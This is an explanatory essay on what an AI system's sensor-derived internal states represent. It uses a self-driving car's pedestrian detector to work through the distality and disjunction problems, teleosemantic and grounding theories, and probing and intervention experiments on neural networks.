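# What an AI system's sensor inputs are about

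## What is asked when we ask what a sensor input is about

A sensor input is the signal that a sensor delivers to a system, such as a camera image, a set of range points from a laser scanner or a satellite-navigation fix. Each signal has many causes. A picture of a street depends on the people in the street, but also on the sun, the lens and the chip behind the lens. Yet a driving program that processes the picture seems to end up in a state about the people, not the chip. Asking what a sensor input is about means asking which of its causes, if any, the resulting internal state represents.

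Brentano's problem, named after the philosopher Franz Brentano (1838–1917), is the general question of how a state of mind can be about something else. Theories of mental content try to answer it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, such a theory should explain why a certain thought is about blossoms forming and not about the sun shining, or about nothing at all. Much of this literature deals with people, frogs and toads. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) extends the discussion to machines, and one of its opening examples is a self-driving car that identifies road signs from its cameras.

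A representation, as the term is used here, is an internal state that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. Its content is what must be true for it to be accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* compares this to speech. Someone who says "Dogs are lively, loyal creatures" asserts something that can be true or false, and a perceptual state likewise has a condition for accuracy that the world may or may not meet.

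### From the pedestrian to the track

A car with a camera, a LiDAR (a laser that measures distances) and a radar approaches a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. Some of the daylight she reflects enters the camera's lens, which focuses it on a chip. If the lens has a focal length of 6 millimetres and she is 1.7 metres tall, her image on the chip is about half a millimetre high. The chip turns the light at each point into a number, and the camera's electronics assemble the numbers into an image file. A neural network processes the file through many layers, each producing a pattern of numerical activation. The last layers output a detection, which consists of a box around part of the image, the label "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Tracking software combines successive detections with the LiDAR and radar measurements into a track, a continuing estimate of one object's position and motion. The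 braking software acts on the track.

Strictly, the sensor input is the image file, but the states that might represent something are the activation, the detection and the track. What the input is "about" is shorthand for what those states represent. The pedestrian is a distal cause of them, a cause out in the environment. The pattern of light on the chip is a proximal cause, one at or near the sensor. The chain also runs back past the pedestrian, since a green signal may have brought her into the road and so helped to cause the detection. An answer can therefore go wrong by picking a cause too close to the sensor or too far beyond the object. Roche and Sober describe the general case the same way in *Disjunction and Distality*, with the right cause in the middle of the chain and a wrong one on either side.

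### How far out, as what, and which one

Someone who asks what the detection is about may want to know whether it is about the woman in the road or the half-millimetre pattern on the chip. Philosophers call this question of how far out the content lies the distality problem, and it applies to people as much as to machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when you see a chair across the room, you represent a solid object at a distance, not light or firings in your retina; otherwise you would not walk over and sit down. But the light and the firings are there every time the chair causes you to see it, so a theory has to explain why you don't represent them too. The usual solutions appeal to what the system is for, or to the fact that its response stays steady while the light varies.

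Even if the content does lie 20 metres out, the detection could represent the thing there as a pedestrian, an upright shape of a certain size, or an obstacle. This question about the attributed property is known as the "vertical" problem, which Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, contrasts with the "horizontal" problem of distance. Two engineers can agree that the detection is about something in the road and disagree about whether the network responds to people or only to tall narrow outlines.

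The individual that a representation is about on a given occasion is its referent. If the pedestrian's identical twin stood in her place, wearing identical clothes, the image might not differ by a single pixel. The distance and the attributed property would be the same, but the detection would be about the twin. Schellenberg, in *perceptual content* (2018), builds the referent into the content, so that perceiving two different objects yields two different contents even if the objects match in every quality. Other philosophers keep the individual out of the content and treat it as a separate fact about the occasion. On either view, a description of what the detection attributes, however detailed, cannot determine which twin it is about.

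The Stanford entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses an example to distinguish the referent from the attributed property. You glimpse some crumpled paper blowing down the street and see it as a cat. The paper is what your state aims at on that occasion, which the entry calls the target, following the philosopher Robert Cummins, and *cat* is what your state represents it as. An older version of the entry describes this as a representation "of" the newspaper that represents it "as" a cat. It also warns that philosophers use the two words inconsistently, so they are a poor guide on their own.

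The same questions arise for toads. A cluster of cells in the toad's midbrain, the T5(2) cells, fires when the toad sees a worm. According to Garson, the philosopher Karen Neander takes the firing to mean that there is a small elongated object moving parallel to its longest axis, while others take it to mean that there is an edible snack, or a worm. They all assume that the firing is about the worm and disagree only about which property is attributed to the worm. The distality problem also arises here, because we need to explain why the firing is not about a worm-shaped impression on the retina. Experiments can help identify the attributed property. Baker and colleagues discuss studies which reported that frogs hunt cardboard cut-outs with the shape and movement of worms just as they hunt worms. This suggests that prey detection relies on shape and movement alone, which favours a reading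 like Neander's. It doesn't settle the dispute, because a defender of "edible snack" can reply that a frog that lunges at cardboard has made a mistake.

### Why "whatever causes it" is the wrong answer

The simplest proposal, which philosophers call the crude causal theory, is that a state represents whatever causes it. More precisely, states of type R represent things of type C if and only if Cs cause Rs. Garson says nobody accepts this theory, but it is close to how people explain a camera, and its faults reappear in more careful theories.

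One problem with the crude causal theory is that it doesn't single out any link in the causal chain. The pedestrian causes the detection, but so do the light she reflects, the charge on the chip, the image file and perhaps the green signal, so the theory implies that the detection represents all of them. Landau and Keren (2026) make this point in *The Concept of Representation in ML* about a network or brain that responds to dogs. The dog, the light it reflects and its projection on the retina lie on the same causal path, and causation alone favours none of them.

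The other fault is worse, because it leaves no room for error. If the detector labels a shop mannequin at the kerb "pedestrian", that should count as a mistake. But the mannequin caused the detection, so by the crude theory mannequins are among the things that detections represent. The content is then "pedestrian or mannequin", which is true of the mannequin. The same reasoning removes every other apparent mistake, because whatever causes the detection becomes part of its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* has an example in which dogs and blows to the head both produce the same mental symbol. In the car, a voltage spike in the chip could likewise produce the same detection as a pedestrian. Optics also provides many everyday cases. A child-sized dummy 85 centimetres tall at 10 metres casts an image of the same height as a 1.7-metre woman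 at 20 metres.

The disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous, is the difficulty of explaining why a state represents one kind of thing and not "whatever can trigger it". The name comes from the "or" in what a crude theory would say the state represents, which is one trigger or another. The problem also arises when no one has made a mistake. In the Stanford entry's example, Mick talks about his childhood dog, which reminds Scott of his childhood cat. Scott has made no error, yet the crude theory would make talk of dogs part of what his thought of a cat represents. Similarly, a radio warning from another vehicle might cause the car to start a track before any of its sensors detects the pedestrian, but that would not make the track about radio messages.

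A natural repair is to say that the state represents whichever cause goes with it most reliably. Roche and Sober examined eight basic theories of this kind and 240 hybrids, all of which use only candidate causes and probabilities. Several handle disjunction and several others handle distality, but none handles both.

An example with invented figures shows how two of the basic theories fail. On a test track, the car passes a pedestrian 1,000 times and detects her 900 times. It also passes a mannequin 400 times and labels it "pedestrian" 300 times.

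- Choose the content that is most probable given a detection. For "pedestrian" the probability is 900/1,200, or 0.75. For "pedestrian or mannequin" it is 1. The disjunction wins, and this is no accident of the figures, since "X or Y" can never be less probable than X.
- Choose instead the content that makes a detection most probable. "Pedestrian" now scores 0.90 and "pedestrian or mannequin" only 1,200/1,400, or about 0.86, so the mannequin is out. But the pedestrian affects the detector only by way of the light pattern on the chip, and glare sometimes spoils the pattern. If the detector fires in 96% of the passes in which the pattern does form, the pattern scores 0.96 and beats the pedestrian.

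Solving one problem creates the other. Roche and Sober take this result as extra motivation for theories that use something besides probabilities, though they don't conclude that every probabilistic approach is hopeless. Landau and Keren point to function as one such addition, meaning what the state contributes to the system and what evolution, learning or design has fitted it to do.

### Carrying information and representing

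Machine-learning engineers use "representation" more freely. In the loosest sense that Baker and colleagues describe, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, so your heart rate represents your level of excitement. This relation is better called "carrying information", and it differs from representing in two ways that matter for the car.

A signal can carry information about several things at once. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell's activity carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of surface texture. The car's activation likewise carries information about the pedestrian, the time of day and the dirt on the lens. If we want to say that it represents the pedestrian and not the dirt, we need to appeal to something more than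 information.

Information also cannot be mistaken. The philosopher Fred Dretske used a strict notion of information, which he called indication: a state indicates a condition only if, given the state and normal background circumstances, the condition is certain to hold. A doorbell indicates a visitor as long as only visitors ring it. If squirrels start ringing doorbells, the bell stops indicating visitors, so it can't indicate one falsely. Looser statistical notions of information don't allow for error either. Baker and colleagues compare an ordinary observer with one who wears prism glasses that flip the image. Their visual states are equally informative, but the wearer reaches to the wrong side. Suppose a mechanic remounts the car's camera five degrees off its old direction and nobody recalibrates it. The information is intact, because anyone who knew the angle could recover the pedestrian's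 true position from the image. But the camera-based estimate puts her about 1.75 metres to one side, possibly out of the car's path. To call that estimate wrong, we need a notion of content that information does not provide.

The gap also affects comparisons between networks. Landau and Keren criticise the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that large models converge on similar internal codes because they all approximate one underlying reality. The evidence for it is that inputs with similar codes in one model tend to have similar codes in another. But even a perfect match of this kind between two pedestrian detectors would not show whether both represent pedestrians or both represent upright shapes.

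### Wrong about something, or about nothing

When the detector labels the mannequin at 20 metres "pedestrian", the detection is about the mannequin but classifies it wrongly. This is misrepresentation, in which a representation has a referent but attributes to it a property it lacks. A misrepresentation can still be right in other respects, as this detection is about the mannequin's position.

Now suppose that low sun scatters inside the lens and leaves a blotch on the chip with roughly the outline of a person. The car registers a pedestrian 20 metres ahead on an empty road. The detection purports to pick out an individual but picks out none, which is reference failure. The human counterpart is hallucination, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* defines as an experience that seems exactly like perceiving a real object when no object of that kind is there.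 Schellenberg calls the content in such a case "gappy" because it has a place for an object but nothing fills it. An attacker who feeds a false signal to the sensor may be trying to cause the same failure.

Baker and colleagues use "misrepresentation" more broadly. They apply it to the state that makes a robot hand grasp at empty air as though a solid object were there. The broader use does no harm for their purpose, which is to find the state that causes a faulty action. For the car, the distinction is worth keeping, since a driver who learns that the "pedestrian" is a mannequin should still steer around it.

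### What depends on the answer

Whether a detection is in error at all depends on the content we attribute to it. The two mishaps come out as follows:

| Content of the detection | Mannequin at 20 metres | Lens flare, empty road |
|---|---|---|
| Person-shaped light pattern on the chip | accurate | accurate |
| Upright shape 20 metres ahead | accurate | reference failure |
| Obstacle 20 metres ahead | accurate | reference failure |
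| Pedestrian 20 metres ahead | misrepresentation | reference failure |

A tester who records the mannequin as a false positive has therefore already chosen the last row. That may well be the right choice, given what the detector is for, but the tester needs a reason for it, and the label "pedestrian" that a programmer attached to the output isn't a reason by itself.

Explanations of behaviour depend on content too. Saying that the car braked because its track represented a pedestrian 20 metres ahead explains the timing and force of its braking, and also why it braked the same way on the empty road. There, the track caused braking that would have been appropriate if someone had been ahead. A complete explanation in terms of voltages could still leave out what the braking had to do with pedestrians.

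An AI system needs more than sensitivity to its surroundings to perceive them. A photocell that opens a door is sensitive to people but doesn't perceive them. To perceive a pedestrian, a self-driving car would at least need a state with content about things in the road, and arguably one that refers to her and not her twin. Landau and Keren accept the engineering use of "representation", but they object when researchers shift from it to the philosophical use without saying what determines a state's content.

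None of this bears directly on consciousness. The Stanford entry on teleological theories notes that theories of content are not usually theories of how we understand contents or are conscious of them. The car's track could accurately represent a pedestrian even if the car had no experience, and an argument that the car does have experience would need premises about consciousness as well.

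## Establishing that an internal state represents something

We need a reason to think the car's detection is about anything before we ask whether it is about a pedestrian or about the light on a chip. Carrying information isn't enough, since the car's tyre pressure carries information about the weather and nobody thinks the tyres represent the weather.

*The Vector Grounding Problem*, by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023), proposes a stricter test. They wrote it for large language models, many of which learn from text alone, but it applies to any trained network. They start from a puzzle that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to further entries, so the learner never finds out what any word stands for. Harnad thought that early AI programs,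 which manipulated symbols by rule, had the same problem. A neural network computes with vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of symbols, but a vector can just as easily lead only to other vectors.

"Grounding" has several meanings in AI research, including linking words to sensory images and linking statements to a database. Coelho Mollo and Millière count five and argue that only referential grounding matters here, meaning whatever connects a representation to the thing it represents. Linking the word "pedestrian" to a stored picture of a pedestrian, for example, does not explain what makes the picture about pedestrians. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that only referential grounding matters here, but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

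### Information plus a history of selection

The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions. A state must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

The information condition is easy to meet, and Coelho Mollo and Millière call it the easiest part of their investigation because informational relations are abundant. The causal chain can also be long. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still talk about it because books and other people connect them to it.

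The selection condition is the most important one. It relies on a theory from the philosophy of biology that says a trait's function is whatever past effect explains why the trait still exists. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Hearts still exist because past hearts pumped blood, so pumping is their function and thumping isn't. Similarly, certain neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, because evolution favoured them for carrying information about edges. One of these neurons misrepresents if it fires when there is no edge.

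In a neural network, training selects which internal patterns persist. Engineers show the pedestrian detector an image in which someone has drawn a box around each person. The network outputs its own boxes, a formula turns the mismatch into an error score, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the score. Over many thousands of images, a pattern of activation tends to survive these adjustments if it occurs with pedestrians and so helps later layers place the boxes. By the end of training, the pattern is there because it carried information about pedestrians. If lens flare later produces the same pattern on an empty road, the pattern is failing to do what training kept it for.

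An advantage over the probabilistic theories in the previous section is that the state doesn't have to be right most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that an animal may benefit from a predator detector that gives many false alarms, since missing one predator could be fatal. Engineers might tune a pedestrian detector the same way, and it could represent pedestrians even if most of its detections were false.

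The selection condition also allows the activation to represent the pedestrian but not the dirt on the lens. If information about dirt never reduced the error score, the activation doesn't represent dirt. But if the training images included dirty lenses and the network learned to discount smudges, some pattern of activation may well have survived because it carried information about dirt, and that pattern would represent dirt.

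### Why a camera feed is not enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither images nor a robot body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding, because grounding depends on a system's learning history. They therefore deny that grounding is easier to achieve in a network with a camera than in a chatbot.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's test case is CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with captions. CLIP converts batches of paired images and captions into vectors, and training adjusts it so that matching pairs get similar vectors and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. Training rewards only good matching, and Coelho Mollo and Millière see no clear pressure for CLIP to develop states that track the world beyond what the matching requires. They therefore call its referential grounding doubtful.

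This is probably the weakest part of their argument. They tentatively accept that a network trained only to predict moves in a board game can come to represent the board, because keeping track of the board is an efficient way to predict the moves. Keeping track of dogs might likewise be an efficient way for CLIP to match pictures of dogs with captions about dogs. They could answer that a game has fixed pieces and strict rules, so prediction favours an accurate internal copy of the board, while web captions are much messier. I think that makes CLIP a less certain example of the same kind.

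The same issue arises when a language model directs a robot. In SayCan, a 2022 system, a language model breaks a spoken instruction into steps that a robot then performs. Nobody trains the language model further on whether the robot succeeds, so the robot's contact with the world doesn't change the language model's states. In a later blog post about the paper, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with recent "vision language action" models such as Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence. Developers train these models on images, language, readings of the robot's own posture, and sequences of actions. At least some internal states then persist because they helped the model choose actions that changed the world in the intended way. However, training on recorded actions may reward a model for reproducing the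 recording, whether or not the actions achieve their goal. The model's states are then connected to success in the world through the decisions of whoever selected the recordings.

The pedestrian detector falls between CLIP and these robots. Its error score measures agreement with a box that a person drew, which resembles CLIP's matching task but also resembles a way of training chatbots that Coelho Mollo and Millière accept. When human judges rank a chatbot's answers by factual accuracy and developers train the model on the rankings, training preserves internal states because they carry information about the facts, even though the model receives only rankings. Annotators likewise draw boxes where they see people, so the detector plausibly meets the selection condition, at least where their labels are right.

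A driving company might also start from a general image model and train it only briefly on street scenes. This raises the question of whether so little training can make the difference between representing pedestrians and representing nothing. Grindrod, a critic of the argument about chatbots, thought it odd that a relatively marginal procedure could have this effect when earlier training explains most of what the models can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performing impressively is separate from having content. A short period of training can introduce a new standard of success without adding much skill.

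### Starting from what the system achieves

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on a closely related account by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Shea starts with an outcome that the system produces robustly, meaning across a range of inputs and despite disturbances. Something must also have stabilised the outcome, such as natural selection, its contribution to an organism's survival, or learning with feedback. On his account, internal states get their content from whichever of their relations to the world explain how the system produces that outcome.

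For the car, the outcome might be stopping before it hits anyone, in rain and at dusk as well as on clear days. Suppose an internal state correlates with both a pedestrian's distance and the colour of her coat. Only the correlation with distance helps to explain how the car stops in time, so the state represents her distance and not the colour of her coat.

Shea also allows representation to rest on relations other than correlation. In a map, the arrangement of the marks corresponds to the arrangement of the places. Many driving systems keep an overhead grid of the road in which neighbouring cells stand for neighbouring patches of ground. If the planning software uses the neighbour relation to find a clear path, the correspondence is part of what the grid represents. A test of only the correlation between each cell and its patch of ground would miss this.

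The two accounts should agree in most cases, since a state that training kept for its information will usually be one whose information explains the system's success. They could disagree about a correlation that explains the system's current success but played no part in training, though such cases are rare because Shea requires that something has stabilised the outcome.

### What the surroundings and other people contribute

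In *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2021) apply the philosophy of language to AI systems. They imagine a woman called Lucie whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a program, SmartCredit, has given her a score of 550. She asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network, which has ten layers of 128 neurons each and about 150,000 weighted connections, and lets her watch her data pass through it. This doesn't answer her question, because the same initial network, trained on other data, could have become a program for guessing people's favourite films. The bank's explanation becomes relevant to credit only when it describes the training, in which programmers scored the network against human credit officers' assessments of millions of old cases.

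Cappelen and Dever defend externalism about AI content, the view that what a state means depends partly on things outside the system, such as its causal history. But they think existing externalist theories are modelled too closely on human beings. The philosopher Saul Kripke, for example, traced a name back through a chain of speakers to the occasion when someone introduced it. Nobody introduces a neural network's output in this way, so Cappelen and Dever look for a more abstract version of the same connection in SmartCredit's history. Among rival theories, they suggest preferring the one that gives interpreters the most knowledge.

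This helps with borderline cases, such as whether someone riding a kick scooter or pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. The detector's weights may not settle the question, but traffic law and the annotators' instructions might. Coelho Mollo and Millière can say something similar, because those instructions shaped the boxes and the boxes shaped the weights. The views would give different answers if the practice changed after training, for example if regulators reclassified scooter riders as pedestrians. If selection fixes the content, the old detector would keep its old content until someone retrained it, so leaving out scooter riders would not be an error. If the community's current practice also counts, the detector might start misrepresenting scooter riders on the day the rule changed, even though its weights had not changed.

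### Whether the content belongs to the car or to the engineers

Ants might trace a word in the sand by chance. The marks would mean something to a passing reader, but nothing about the ants gives the marks a meaning of their own. Philosophers call content that depends on an interpreter "derived", and content that a state has regardless of interpretation "original" or "intrinsic". One possible view is that all machine content is derived, so a system's pedestrian detection is about a pedestrian only because engineers and users read it that way.

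In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wolfgang Stegemann argues that meaning comes from outside the system, through the people who produce the training data, set the targets and interpret the outputs. A thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and he thinks that more causal complexity makes no difference in principle. Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, asks about the PID controller, a simple feedback device whose internal states are also there because they guide successful behaviour.

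In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room warms and breaks a contact, which switches off the heating. The bend carries information about temperature, the designer chose the strip for that reason, and the device uses the bend to control the heating, so the bend seems to pass every part of the test. A sceptic may say that if this is all representing takes, we learn very little by showing that the car represents pedestrians.

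Part of the answer is that Coelho Mollo and Millière never claim that representing requires understanding. The edge-detecting neurons don't understand edges, and Stegemann's remark about the thermometer would apply to them too.

They could also accept the conclusion, because they allow that many simple biological systems have states with intrinsic meaning and that artefacts can acquire functions through design. On that reading, a thermostat with a jammed strip really does misrepresent the temperature of the room. The test still excludes many things that carry information. The tyres, for example, carry information about the weather, but nobody fitted them for that reason.

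A stricter reply is that a state has content only if mentioning the content explains something that a plain mechanical description leaves out. The thermostat hardly meets this test, since one kind of bend always breaks the contact and we can say so without mentioning representation. With the car, the pedestrian may be near or far, in sunlight or in headlights, facing the camera or half hidden by a van. The patterns on the chip have very little in common across these cases, but a pedestrian is present in all of them, and the car responds to them in a similar way. This steadiness is known as constancy, and it matters again for the question of distance. I think this is the better reply, though it leaves a grey area between the metal strip and the detector, which seems tolerable.

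None of these replies deals with the worry that humans supply the functions, since engineers chose the error score. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish how a state came to have its meaning from whether it has meaning without an interpreter. A child learns many of its words from its parents, but once it has learned them, its thoughts don't depend on anyone's interpretation. The detector is similar in one respect. If every engineer forgot what a given channel stood for, the channel would still respond to pedestrians, and the reason it exists would still be that this response lowered the error score.

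A defender of derived content can reply that lowering the error score counts as success only because people wanted it lowered. That may be true, in which case the detector's functions depend on people's goals in a way that a frog's do not. Even so, the two views often agree about whether a particular detection is correct. On both, a "pedestrian" output on an empty road is wrong. They differ when the engineers misunderstand their own system. Suppose the engineers label a channel "pedestrian", but training kept it because it carried information about upright shapes of any kind. When a lamp post activates the channel, the output is an error on the interpretation view, but on the selection view it is accurate and the engineers' label is wrong.

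Relying on history has a drawback, however. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained language model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained one. By their test, its states represent nothing, even though it produces the same outputs. Similarly, a car whose untrained network matched a trained one by chance would brake for the pedestrian exactly as the trained car does. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this result, arguing that nothing in the untrained network's past makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. They add that even brief further training would begin to change this. The example has little bearing on real fleets, where every production car runs a copy of weights that a company trained elsewhere. The copy exists because of the original's training, so it can plausibly inherit the original's functions.

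### Running the test on a network

Engineers look for evidence that a state carries information about something, that the system uses that information, and that training kept the state for that reason. They usually look for the information with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations.

One layer of the car's image network might produce 512 numbers for every camera frame (all figures here are invented). Engineers collect 10,000 frames, half with a pedestrian within 30 metres. To build a probe, they use 8,000 of these frames to fit one weight for each of the 512 numbers, so that the weighted sum is high when a pedestrian is present and low otherwise. They then test the probe on the remaining 2,000 frames. If it classifies 1,900 correctly, its accuracy is 95%, compared with 50% for guessing.

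The probe is deliberately simple. Baker and colleagues distinguish having information from having it in a usable format. The signal leaving the retina contains information about which object someone is looking at, but extracting it takes a complicated calculation. A large network used as a probe might do that calculation itself, so engineers would learn little about the layer from its success. A weighted sum can succeed only if the layer already has the information in a usable format.

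A high score can still be misleading. If most frames with pedestrians also show a zebra crossing and most of the others don't, a probe that detects crossings will score almost as well as one that detects people. The engineers should therefore include frames of empty crossings and of people far from any crossing. A probe also tests only for features the experimenter chose. Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that a network's contents may not match human concepts at all. The layer might track something like "thing that could enter the lane", which would include dogs and rolling balls, and a probe for pedestrians would then score fairly well but not perfectly.

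*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, on questions that referred to something either in words or by an image. Forcing the models to rely on the image halved their ability to recall facts about the thing. These failures correlated with distinct patterns in the models' internal states, and probes on those states flagged unreliable answers with over 92% accuracy. How impressive that is depends on the mix of answers, since if 80% of them were reliable, a probe that never flagged anything would score 80%. Because the result is a correlation, it shows that information about the failure is present inside the model, but not that the model uses it.

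To show that a system uses an internal state, researchers change the activations and watch the output. The clearest case that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe is Othello-GPT, a network with no camera. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained it only to predict the next move in written records of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Nanda and colleagues later found directions in its activations that encode whether each square is "mine", "yours" or "empty". In Othello, a player must trap at least one opposing piece between two of their own, so changing the owner of a single piece can change which moves are legal. When they altered the activations to flip one piece from "yours" to "mine", the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

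This experiment is strong because researchers can predict from the rules of Othello what should change. Driving allows similar predictions because physics links distance to braking. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car that must stop within 20 metres needs to slow at about 4.8 metres per second squared, ignoring any delay. To stop within 40 metres, it needs only half that deceleration. So if a direction in the activations encodes the pedestrian's distance, and engineers shift the activations along it from 20 to 40 metres, the braking command should drop by about half. They should also shift the activations equally far in a random direction. If the braking changes just as much, the experiment has shown only that disturbing the network affects the braking.

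Even a perfect result wouldn't show whether the state represents a pedestrian or an upright shape, because both would call for the same braking. It also wouldn't show that training selected the state for this use. To test that, engineers can examine saved copies of the network from different stages of training and see whether the direction appears as the detector's errors fall. They can also delete the direction from the finished network and measure how much its errors rise on the original training images. If they rise sharply, the direction helped with the training task, which would explain why training kept it. If they don't, the network may be carrying the information as a by-product, even though a probe can read it easily.

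### Encoder, tracker or whole vehicle

A driving system has parts with different histories, although this report has so far used "the car" and "the network" almost interchangeably. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss AI systems that combine a language model with memory, search and other tools, and ask whether the content belongs to the model, a planning component or the whole system. They suggest that different components may acquire content in different ways. The same question arises for the car, where the candidates include the image encoder (the part that turns a picture into activations), the tracker and the vehicle as a whole.

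Suppose that the company took its encoder from a captioning project and froze its weights. The reasoning about CLIP makes it doubtful that the encoder's states represent pedestrians, although they carry plenty of information about them. There is a much stronger case that the layers the company trained on top, to turn those states into detections, represent pedestrians. Even if the company tried several encoders and kept the one that found people best, that selection acted on the encoder as a whole and gave no particular pattern inside it a function.

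The tracker may involve no learning. Often engineers have programmed it with separate variables for an object's position and speed, and its functions come from design, as the thermostat's do. Of the candidates, only the whole vehicle brakes or hits anyone, so it is the natural choice when Shea's question is about stopping short of people. But it is too coarse for locating a mistake. If the detection layers place the pedestrian correctly and the tracker then assigns her position to a parked van, the vehicle has made a mistake even though the detection was accurate.

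It is reasonable to attribute a content to the smallest part whose state meets both conditions for it, and to say that the car represents something only when that state helps control what the car does. Usually, the detection represents what kind of thing the pedestrian 20 metres ahead is, and the track represents where she is and how she is moving. An encoder running on a test bench can still contain information about her, and with the right training its states can represent her, but no car represents her because the encoder isn't connected to one.

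## Deciding how far up the causal chain the content lies

A detection can pass the tests of the previous section and still represent the light on the chip rather than the woman in the road. Pedestrians and the patterns they cast on the chip occur together in almost every training image. If training kept a state because it correlated with pedestrians, it kept the state just as much because it correlated with pedestrian-like patterns. Philosophers have proposed several rules for when a state represents the distant object rather than the pattern at the sensor. All of them add something to correlation, because correlation alone tends to favor the pattern.

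### Why correlation favours the sensor

Three events can occur in a single camera frame: a pedestrian is ahead (D), a pedestrian-like pattern forms on the chip (P), and the detector fires (R). D affects R only through P. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pedestrian is ahead in 10% of frames. The pattern forms in 95% of those frames, and something else produces it in 2% of the frames without a pedestrian. The detector fires on 98% of frames with the pattern and 1% of frames without it.

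- The pattern forms in 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.113 of all frames.
- The detector fires in 0.113 × 0.98 + 0.887 × 0.01 ≈ 0.120 of all frames.
- When it fires, the probability that the pattern is on the chip is 0.111/0.120, or about 0.93.
- It fires in about 93% of the frames with a pedestrian, so when it fires the probability that one is ahead is 0.093/0.120, or about 0.78.

The detector is therefore a better guide to the pattern than to the pedestrian, but this order can reverse. On a crowded shopping street, a pedestrian might be ahead in 90% of frames, but the pattern might form in only 60% of those because people hide one another. If the detector also fires on 10% of frames without the pattern, and the other figures stay the same, a firing makes the pattern about 92% probable and a pedestrian about 98% probable. The pedestrian is more probable because one is usually there even when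 the detector fires without the pattern.

Roche and Sober prove that in every chain of this kind, the nearer cause makes the firing more probable than the farther one does. Information theory has a matching result, the data-processing inequality. Mutual information measures, in bits, how far learning about one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. The inequality implies that R carries at least as much information about P as about D. Once you know whether the pattern formed, learning about the pedestrian tells you nothing more about the detector, so P and D together carry exactly as much information about R as P does alone. But P and D together also carry at least as much as D alone. In the first example, R carries about 0.44 bits about the pattern and 0.32 bits about the pedestrian.

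This is a problem for theories on which a state represents whatever it depends on most strongly. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, give the example of the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that most researchers take to represent faces. Cells in the thalamus, which process visual signals earlier, are also active whenever a face is in view, and activity in the face area normally depends on them even more strongly than on faces. Such a theory then implies that the face area represents the thalamus, and likewise that a detection in the car represents the second-to-last layer of its own network.

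Chris Eliasmith, who defends a theory of this type, adds that a state can't represent anything connected to it by the system's own internal computation. This rules out the thalamus, but Artiga and Sebastián point out that it does not rule out photons. It also rules out too much, since some brain states are about the brain or the body. A car may likewise have a diagnostic state whose purpose is to report an overheating chip. Artiga and Sebastián suggest appealing to function instead, but add that if function correctly settles how far up the causal chain the content lies, it is no longer obvious what information contributes.

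### What the system is supposed to respond to

Karen Neander's theory uses function in this way. In her sense, a system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. A visual system has a response function if selection favoured it for going into a certain state in response to a certain kind of thing. The state then represents that kind of thing. For example, if a system evolved to go into a particular state in response to red, that state represents red even when something else triggers it.

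Anything the system responds to has many properties, so Neander needs a way to say which of them matters. Her test, which Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, quotes, compares two properties of one event. The event causes a response in virtue of D rather than Q if two things are true:

- had the event been D but not Q, the response would still have occurred;
- had the event been Q but not D, it would not have occurred.

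By this test, the toad's cells respond to a worm's shape and motion and not to its being food, because cardboard with the right shape and motion triggers the cells, while food without that shape and motion does not. Philosophers call this property-sensitive causation.

Engineers could test the car's detector with a mannequin, which has an upright human outline but isn't a person, and with someone crouching under a rain poncho, who is a person without that outline. If the detector fires at the mannequin and misses the crouching person, it responds to the outline. If it fires only at the crouching person, it responds to people, or at least to something closer to people than an outline. If it fires at both, the test doesn't settle which it responds to, because it can fire without either property.

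The test doesn't settle how far up the causal chain the content lies. It would always pick out the nearer link, since the detector would fire at the right pattern of light even if no pedestrian were there, and wouldn't fire at a pedestrian if the light from them never reached the chip. Neander accepts that a visual system has the function of responding to the light as well as to the object. Evolution selected the toad's visual system for responding to worms, which it does by responding to light.

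Her solution relies on an asymmetry between means and end, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out as a second condition on content. Evolution favoured the response to worm-shaped patterns of light because it was a means of responding to worms, not the other way round, so the content is the worm. Training likewise kept the detector's response to certain patterns because it was a way of finding pedestrians.

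Garson describes a version of the asymmetry in terms of information, in which the pattern carries information about the worm but the worm carries none about the pattern. This asymmetry does not hold for mutual information, which is symmetric, so the pedestrian carries as much of it about the pattern as the pattern carries about her. Neander's notion of information is causal. Collier (2018) explains in *Seeing Past Causes* that, on this notion, an effect carries information about its cause, which gives the relation a direction.

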